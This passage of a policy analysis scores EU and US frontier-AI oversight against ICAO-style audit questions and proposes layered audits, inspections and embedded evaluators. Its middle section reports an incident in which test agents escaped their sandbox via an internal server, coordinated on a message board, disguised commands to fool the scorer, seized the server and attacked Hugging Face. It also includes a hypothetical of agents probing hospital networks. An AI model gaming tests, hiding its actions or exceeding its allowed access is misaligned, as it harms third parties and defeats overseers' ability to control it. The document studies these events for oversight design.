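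New York also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. A developer that fails to file one can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. One that hides an incident or ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

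For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. New York's office also cannot order the developer to withdraw a model, so the American side fails question 8a.

Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper calls this the only such requirement in American AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs and bars payments that depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can forbid it to take notes or remove documents. State officials are entitled to see only a redacted report.

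### The laws California passed in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws, both about who checks AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", private bodies with demonstrated skill in assessing AI risks.

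Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive if someone later sues over harm from a model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and another would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The legislature dropped both ideas.

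California therefore still divides the work among three bodies. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the attorney general seeks penalties, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law each year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). None of them has the general task of checking developers, so the answer to question 3a is "no" for December 2026. It will change to "yes" when New York's office starts work.

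### Staff, tools and enforcement so far

The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5–10 million a year on a 2025 version of the auditor registry, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate covered registering auditors and receiving complaints about them, but not examining models. New York will charge large developers for its office's costs, which should make the office less dependent on the state budget, but the law doesn't set a staffing level.

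Independent testing can be expensive too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as the ones in the attack. Its conclusions may still be right, but an authority that needed the same help would fail question 5b.

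It is too early to judge enforcement. By December, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had held its powers for only four months, so even its complete files would show little about whether developers correct faults on time. This draft marks the questions that depend on such files as unknown, except where the law itself rules out a "yes".

### The marks and the scores

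The table also looks ahead to January 2028, when all three state laws will be in operation if Congress does not override them and California meets its own deadline:

| Question | EU, December 2026 | US, December 2026 | US, January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Power over developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1b. Access to models in testing | No | No | No |
| 2a. Duty to assess risks and act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
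| 2b. Minimum level of safety | No | No | No |
| 3a. Responsible authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3b. Enough staff and money | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4a. Minimum qualifications | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4b. Qualified people in post | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5a. Guidance for developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5b. Ability to test models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6a. Approval before release | No | No | No |
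| 6b. Independent check before release | No | No | No |
| 7a. Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7b. Planned inspections | Unknown | No | No |
| 8a. Fines and power to stop a model | Yes | No | No |
| 8b. Faults corrected | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these marks are debatable. The United States passes on guidance because its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, but the framework is voluntary and not tied to any of the state laws. Illinois's yearly audits do not count as planned inspections because the developer hires the auditor. Someone who saw them as delegated oversight might give a "yes" once the audits were under way.

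The "yes" for incident reports is also generous. In New York and Illinois, an incident counts as critical only in cases such as a death or injury from loss of control, a catastrophe that has happened, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The break-in at the Medicare portal probably meets none of these tests, so the 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

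ICAO's formula, the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, gives these results:

| | EU, December 2026 | US, December 2026 | US, January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns left out | 7 of 11 (63.6%) | 4 of 12 (33.3%) | 6 of 12 (50.0%) |
| Unknowns counted as failures | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 4 of 16 (25.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |
| Elements 6–8, unknowns left out | 2 of 4 (50.0%) | 1 of 5 (20.0%) | 1 of 5 (20.0%) |
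| Elements 6–8, unknowns as failures | 2 of 6 (33.3%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) |

Without the state laws, the United States would pass only the question on guidance and score 1 out of 16, or 6.3 per cent.

ICAO would use the second row, since it marks a question unsatisfactory when a state does not provide enough evidence. That lowers the EU's score by almost 20 points. If the Commission could show its files and pass all five open questions, the EU's score would rise to 75 per cent. The true European figure on these questions could therefore be anywhere from 44 to 75 per cent, which is too wide a range to be much use to a foreign government deciding whether to trust European oversight.

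The American columns show how a score can rise through legislation alone. Counting unknowns as failures, the American score rises by 12.5 points between December 2026 and January 2028, because New York opens an office and Illinois and California set qualifications for auditors. The result for elements 6 to 8 does not change. On elements 1 to 5, the United States would match the EU at five out of ten.

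Even the EU's two passes in elements 6 to 8 are for powers and duties written into law. Nobody can tell from the law whether the Commission would order a large American company to withdraw a model, or how long it would take to decide. A desk audit reveals little about practice without the inspection files that ICAO's auditors ask for.

Each of the sixteen questions is worth 6.25 points, so these scores also depend far more on the wording of each question than ICAO's do. A real audit would need many more questions, including several on subjects such as incident reports, where one "yes" now hides a weakness.

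### A flag for immediate danger

ICAO's significant safety concern applies only to holders of an approval. An AI version needs a different first condition, because neither the EU nor the United States approves models. A workable draft might require all of the following:

1. A developer in the state trains, uses or offers a model, and the authority either allows this or has no power to stop it.
2. The developer does not meet the minimum requirements in the state's own rules or in an agreed international standard.
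3. The result is an immediate risk of serious harm to people in another country.

The procedure would also have to be faster than in Russia's case, where it took 79 days, because software can do a lot of damage in that time. Under this draft, the state would have two days to answer a preliminary concern, and a committee would decide within three more. The committee would immediately tell every government which systems to check. The public would get a general notice 15 days later, without details that could help an attacker.

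Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, trains agents to find security flaws. Its published framework requires it to keep such agents on computers with no internet connection. On 3 March an engineer discovers that the agents have been online for three weeks and have been probing hospital networks in two neighbouring countries. Larkfield blocks those hospitals' addresses and continues training. On 20 March one of the hospitals complains to its government, which alerts the auditors.

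All three conditions hold. The authority that oversees Larkfield has a law like New York's and cannot order Larkfield to stop training. Larkfield has broken its own framework, which the law requires it to follow. The agents are still online and could attack another hospital the same day. The committee would confirm the concern by 25 March and publish a notice on 9 April. At the pace of the Russian case, other governments would not hear of the concern until 7 June.

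The outcome would be different if Larkfield had revised its framework in February to allow "monitored internet access" for agents and published the change with a justification, as New York's law requires. The agents would have done the same things to the same hospitals, but Larkfield would arguably have been following its framework. The second condition would then fail, and the committee could not issue the flag. ICAO's own flag would have been hard to apply to the 737 MAX for the same reason.

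Dropping the second condition and letting the committee judge the danger for itself could avoid this. But the committee would then be telling a government, based on its own opinion, that a lawful activity was unacceptable. Russia called the flag it received political even though ICAO could point to a clear rule against double registration. Without such a rule, the committee would find that accusation much harder to answer.

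### The missing common standards

Both the Larkfield case and the audit as a whole fail because nobody has agreed what the questions should require. Without standards like ICAO's, whoever writes the questions also decides what good oversight is. A powerful state might well refuse to let auditors in, but the lack of agreed standards is an earlier problem, and it would remain even if the state welcomed them.

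For example, the EU and the United States fail both questions about approval, but no international standard requires a state to approve AI models. If the auditors marked both questions as not applicable, the scores that leave out unknowns would rise from 63.6 to 77.8 per cent for the EU and from 33.3 to 40 per cent for the United States.

The choice of questions can even reverse the ranking. Question 8a, on stopping a model, favours the EU. An American might reasonably prefer to ask whether every large developer must have a yearly independent audit, which Illinois will require from 2028 and the AI Act does not. With that question in place of 8a, and European law unchanged, the scores for January 2028 would be as follows:

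| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| With question 8a | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |
| With a question on yearly audits instead | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |

Neither version is obviously unfair, and each government would have an excellent reason to insist on its own.

The lack of standards is also a problem for California's SB 813. An organisation that applies for recognition must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, so two recognised bodies could test the same model in different ways and disagree about it. The law requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the verification bodies must report on their methods every year. This may produce common methods, but probably not before 2028.

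Some existing texts could stand in meanwhile. Besides the EU's Code of Practice, NIST's framework and the American state laws, there is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI, and a code of conduct for developers that the G7 group of large economies agreed in 2023:

| Text | What an auditor could use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Steps for assessing severe risks, security measures, and deadlines for reporting incidents | Agreement from governments outside the EU, and a fixed limit on acceptable risk |
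| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Ten subjects that every safety framework must cover, and a definition of catastrophic risk | A minimum requirement for any of the ten |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for responsibilities, records and internal audits | Tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models |
| NIST framework | A common method for identifying, measuring and managing risks | Binding force and a pass mark |
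| G7 code of conduct | Broad commitments on testing, security and sharing information | Binding force, detail and a wider membership |

The Code of Practice is the best source of detailed questions because it comes closest to describing what a developer should do. The G7 code has more political weight outside Europe, but it is so general that almost any developer could claim to follow it. An auditor could use the G7 code's commitments as the requirements and the Code of Practice's measures as guidance on how to check them, much as ICAO uses its manuals on staffing.

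These texts would not settle which developers the audit covers. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold but below New York's. If the auditors accepted each state's own threshold, a government could improve its score by raising the threshold until it had no developers left to oversee. A common threshold would prevent this, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

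A narrower agreement might be possible sooner. The EU and the three American states already require large developers to assess severe risks, take measures against them, protect their models and report serious incidents. Governments could adopt these four duties as a first common standard, then negotiate the specific numbers one at a time. The reporting deadline is a promising place to begin, because existing rules range from 72 hours to 15 days. If even the 15-day limit had covered the Medicare break-in, and American authorities had been required to pass the report on immediately, Australia would have learned of the break-in about two weeks earlier.

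## When auditing the regulator is not enough

A duty to report incidents works only if the developer notices an incident and accepts that the duty applies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, and California's emergency office later said the state's reporting law did not cover the incident.

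### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the test's creators estimate 30–40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents could install software from an internal server. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could use the server to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

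OpenAI gave this sequence of events in a technical report:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the server, and an OpenAI team notices agents online |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
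| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alert with Hugging Face's announcement and tells the company |
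| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI staff had therefore seen agents on the internet nearly eight weeks before the alert that prompted the company to act. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What the outside investigators could examine

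OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to its offices for six days in July and August. The three received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

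The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of the company's own investigation, all of which a regulator would need to know about. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

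OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR admits that it considered whether its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions. A public inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

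The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. There were too many long transcripts for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse most of the material. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

### Whether a question to the regulator would have revealed the attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. If ICAO-style auditors had checked the office's log of incident reports that month, they could have found it complete, with every report on time, and learned nothing about the attack.

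The narrow definition of a critical incident probably left out the Medicare break-in, and it may leave out this attack too. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all use this definition, and that only its clause on deceiving the developer could apply here. They thought it would be hardest to prove that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

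METR published its evidence on deception 16 days after the hearing. Around 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised. This strengthens the case that the law applied, but the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. It is also a warning for auditors who rely on records, because the agents were altering the records of their own actions, although METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique.

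European law might have covered only a small part of the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. The duty might have applied to Sol's share, because Sol was publicly available, but METR estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

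A broader law would have helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported after the attack that OpenAI was asking for one. But even a duty to report every escape from a test environment would have depended on the people who saw the warnings. Those on call on 27 June thought the test could continue, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand in early July how significant the message board was.

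Auditors would also have been unlikely to visit at the right time. About 54 days passed between the first sighting of agents online and the alert on 19 July. If auditors visited the regulator for 13 days at a random time each year, they would have had an 18 per cent chance of being there for at least part of that period ((54 + 13) ÷ 365). With one visit every 16 years, ICAO's recent pace, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Even if they had been there, the regulator they were visiting knew nothing about the problem.

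As in the Australian case, an audit could have warned other governments beforehand that no American regulator would be able to notice an escape. But auditors could not have learned that an escape was under way by questioning a regulator that had no access to models in testing.

Future audits would be more useful if they also checked what the regulator did about a sample of alerts from the developer's own monitoring systems. If the regulator had received the alert of 27 June, its file would show whether anyone had challenged the decision to continue. But a regulator can account for its response to alerts only if its staff see them, so someone has to check the developer directly.

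### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

International nuclear inspections are the best-known example of direct checks. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium on site, check seals and review camera footage.

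In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency on this model. It would begin with tests of frontier models and later try out inspections of data centres. States that did not meet its requirements could not import the most advanced chips.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer instead. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, pledged to give outsiders roughly the access an employee has. A METR team has started at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR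 can publicly object to these.

| | Audit of a regulator | Nuclear inspection | Embedded evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | The state's authority | Nuclear plants and material | The developer |
| What the checkers see | Laws, staff and a sample of files | Records, material, seals and camera footage | Internal systems, staff and models in development |
| Who consents | The state | The state, by treaty | The company |
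| How soon a problem could show | At the next audit, perhaps years later | From about a month for separated plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium, under the IAEA's traditional goals | The same day, if an evaluator notices it |

Nuclear inspection works best when the danger depends on a material that inspectors can weigh and seal. Advanced chips are physical too, so inspectors could count them and look for a secret training run. But counting chips would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were taking an approved test on OpenAI's own computers. Inspectors can also miss what a state does not declare. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material.

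Evaluators inside OpenAI would have had a much better chance of catching the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but OpenAI's own timeline supports the argument.

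Access alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's employees had it and still let the test continue. An outside evaluator might have judged the alert differently, because they would have had no test results to deliver. But to make a difference, they would have needed someone outside the company to tell who had the power to stop the test.

The present arrangements do not provide this, because they are voluntary and each company chooses its evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer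 should evaluate it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. Other countries have little reason to trust a pledge that a company can reinterpret within two months.

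### How far aviation's advantages carry over to AI

ICAO benefits because nearly every member has aviation to oversee, so all of them share the burden of being audited. Belfield expects international governance of frontier AI to concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so nearly 200 governments would be asking two of them to accept most of the scrutiny.

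AI in general is different, because hospitals, banks and public agencies use it almost everywhere, and many states have data centres. Audits could check how well each state supervises both, and regulators could learn from one another as aviation authorities do. The small number of frontier states also has an advantage, because auditors could visit each of them every year.

AI regulators are also less likely than aviation authorities to understand what they regulate. Arnold and Llerena describe a major knowledge gap between companies and governments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the state's law. The United Kingdom is an exception, since its AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself.

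This weakness is an argument for audits, because auditors can tell that a regulator lacks a team of specialists much more easily than they can tell that a model is dangerous. But the FAA had many engineers and still depended on Boeing's account of the 737 MAX, so hiring specialists would not be enough if they saw only what the developer chose to show them.

Of these conditions, AI is furthest from meeting the one on pace of change. In the Hugging Face case, agents went from one note about a missing file to a message board with about 1,200 users in two months, while ICAO takes two years to set a standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found that the computing thresholds for regulating a model ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some researchers think regulators should revise such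 thresholds every couple of months. An audit could avoid much of this problem by checking the regulator's powers and staff, and leaving the choice of technical tests to people who can change them quickly.

That leaves market access, which gave the FAA so much influence over other authorities. Access to chips could put similar pressure on states over AI. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. A state that wants to build large data centres but cannot make advanced chips would have good reason to accept an audit. But chips give other countries little leverage over the United States, and banning American AI would hurt their own businesses too.

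Audits therefore look most promising for the many states that use AI or want to build more of it with imported chips. They are weakest for the few states that have the most capable models, where a failure could do the most harm abroad.

### What an auditor needs to see and a state would hide

Investigating a model thoroughly requires extensive access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Retraining the model without parts of its training data could also show what caused the behaviour.

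Companies resist some of this even with evaluators they have chosen. Anthropic withholds from METR its models' architecture, customers' data and legally privileged documents. OpenAI allowed METR to include no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in its report, and removed some details of how OpenAI had trained the main model.

A state would probably hide more from foreign auditors than a company hides from METR. It would want to protect military and intelligence uses of AI, defences against model theft, and unpatched software flaws. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the agents had found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product that other companies also use. ICAO borrows auditors from both the United States and China, and neither government would want the other's officials to read a file describing such flaws.

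An auditor of the regulator can work with less technical information. The team could pick ten cases and ask when the regulator learned of each one, who examined it, what they decided and whether the developer complied. Officials could black out the technical details. ICAO's security audits offer a precedent for sharing the results, since other governments learn that a serious concern exists without learning how to exploit it.

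The blacked-out file would show whether the regulator had acted promptly, but the auditors would have to rely on people with full access to judge whether it had understood the model. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems in high-risk industries and found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle governance and security audits under public supervision.

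Some checks give the auditor almost no confidential information. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work it is doing. This could help enforce a limit on training, though it would not show what agents do during a declared test.

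The law can also limit what regulators may share. Arnold and Llerena note that some American states restrict what their officials may pass on about companies' internal use of AI. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows the Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Auditors should check these rules early, because a regulator that cannot warn another country of a danger it has learned about is of little use to that country.

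### Combining audits with inspections

In a layered arrangement, international auditors would check every state's AI regulator, including whether it can detect a new frontier developer on the state's territory. Only the few states that already have such developers would add direct inspection. Their regulators would keep their own inspectors inside the companies, and independent evaluators would work beside them. The evaluators would have a legal right to report to the regulator and, in an emergency, to an international body.

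Suppose this arrangement had existed on 27 June. An evaluator at OpenAI sees the alert, disagrees with the decision to continue and tells the regulator that afternoon. The regulator either orders OpenAI to stop the test or records why it did not. When the international auditors next visit, they pick this case from the files and check what happened. The evaluator might still have misjudged the alert, but OpenAI would no longer have had sole control over the decision.

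Scholefield and colleagues would go further and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That would deal with a regulator that refused to act, but it would require states to give foreign officials power over some of their most valuable companies. An emergency right to warn other governments would require less of states.

The following rough estimate of the yearly cost assumes ten frontier developers in two states. Two of the figures are based on METR's work, which involved a six-person team at Anthropic and roughly $400,000 of computing at OpenAI. The other figures are invented, including the costs of $400,000 per specialist and $150,000 per audit.

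| Part of the arrangement | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of 193 states, one every five years | 39 × $150,000 | $5.9 million |
| Independent evaluators | 10 developers × 6 people × $400,000 | $24 million |
| Computing for investigations | 10 developers × 4 a year × $400,000 | $16 million |
| Regulators' own staff in the two frontier states | 2 × 200 people × $400,000 | $160 million |
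| Total | | $205.9 million |

On these assumptions, the audits account for about 3 per cent of the total, and the regulators' own staff for more than three-quarters. The figure of 200 people is in line with Stein and colleagues' rough estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. Fees on frontier developers could cover the total, which is about one year's share of the $1 billion or more that Anthropic alone expects to invest in AI safety over five years under its agreement with Accenture.

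Suitable people may be harder to find than the money. METR has already investigated OpenAI's agents and is now working inside Anthropic. A few dozen more evaluators would have to come from the same small field in which developers recruit. Each would also be another person who could leak a company's secrets or have them stolen. Limits on moving between evaluators and developers would protect the evaluators' independence but make their jobs less attractive.

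The arrangement would also reverse the bargain behind nuclear safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states that do not have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors. Inspecting frontier developers would put the heaviest burden on the states furthest ahead in AI, which least need anything the others can offer in return.
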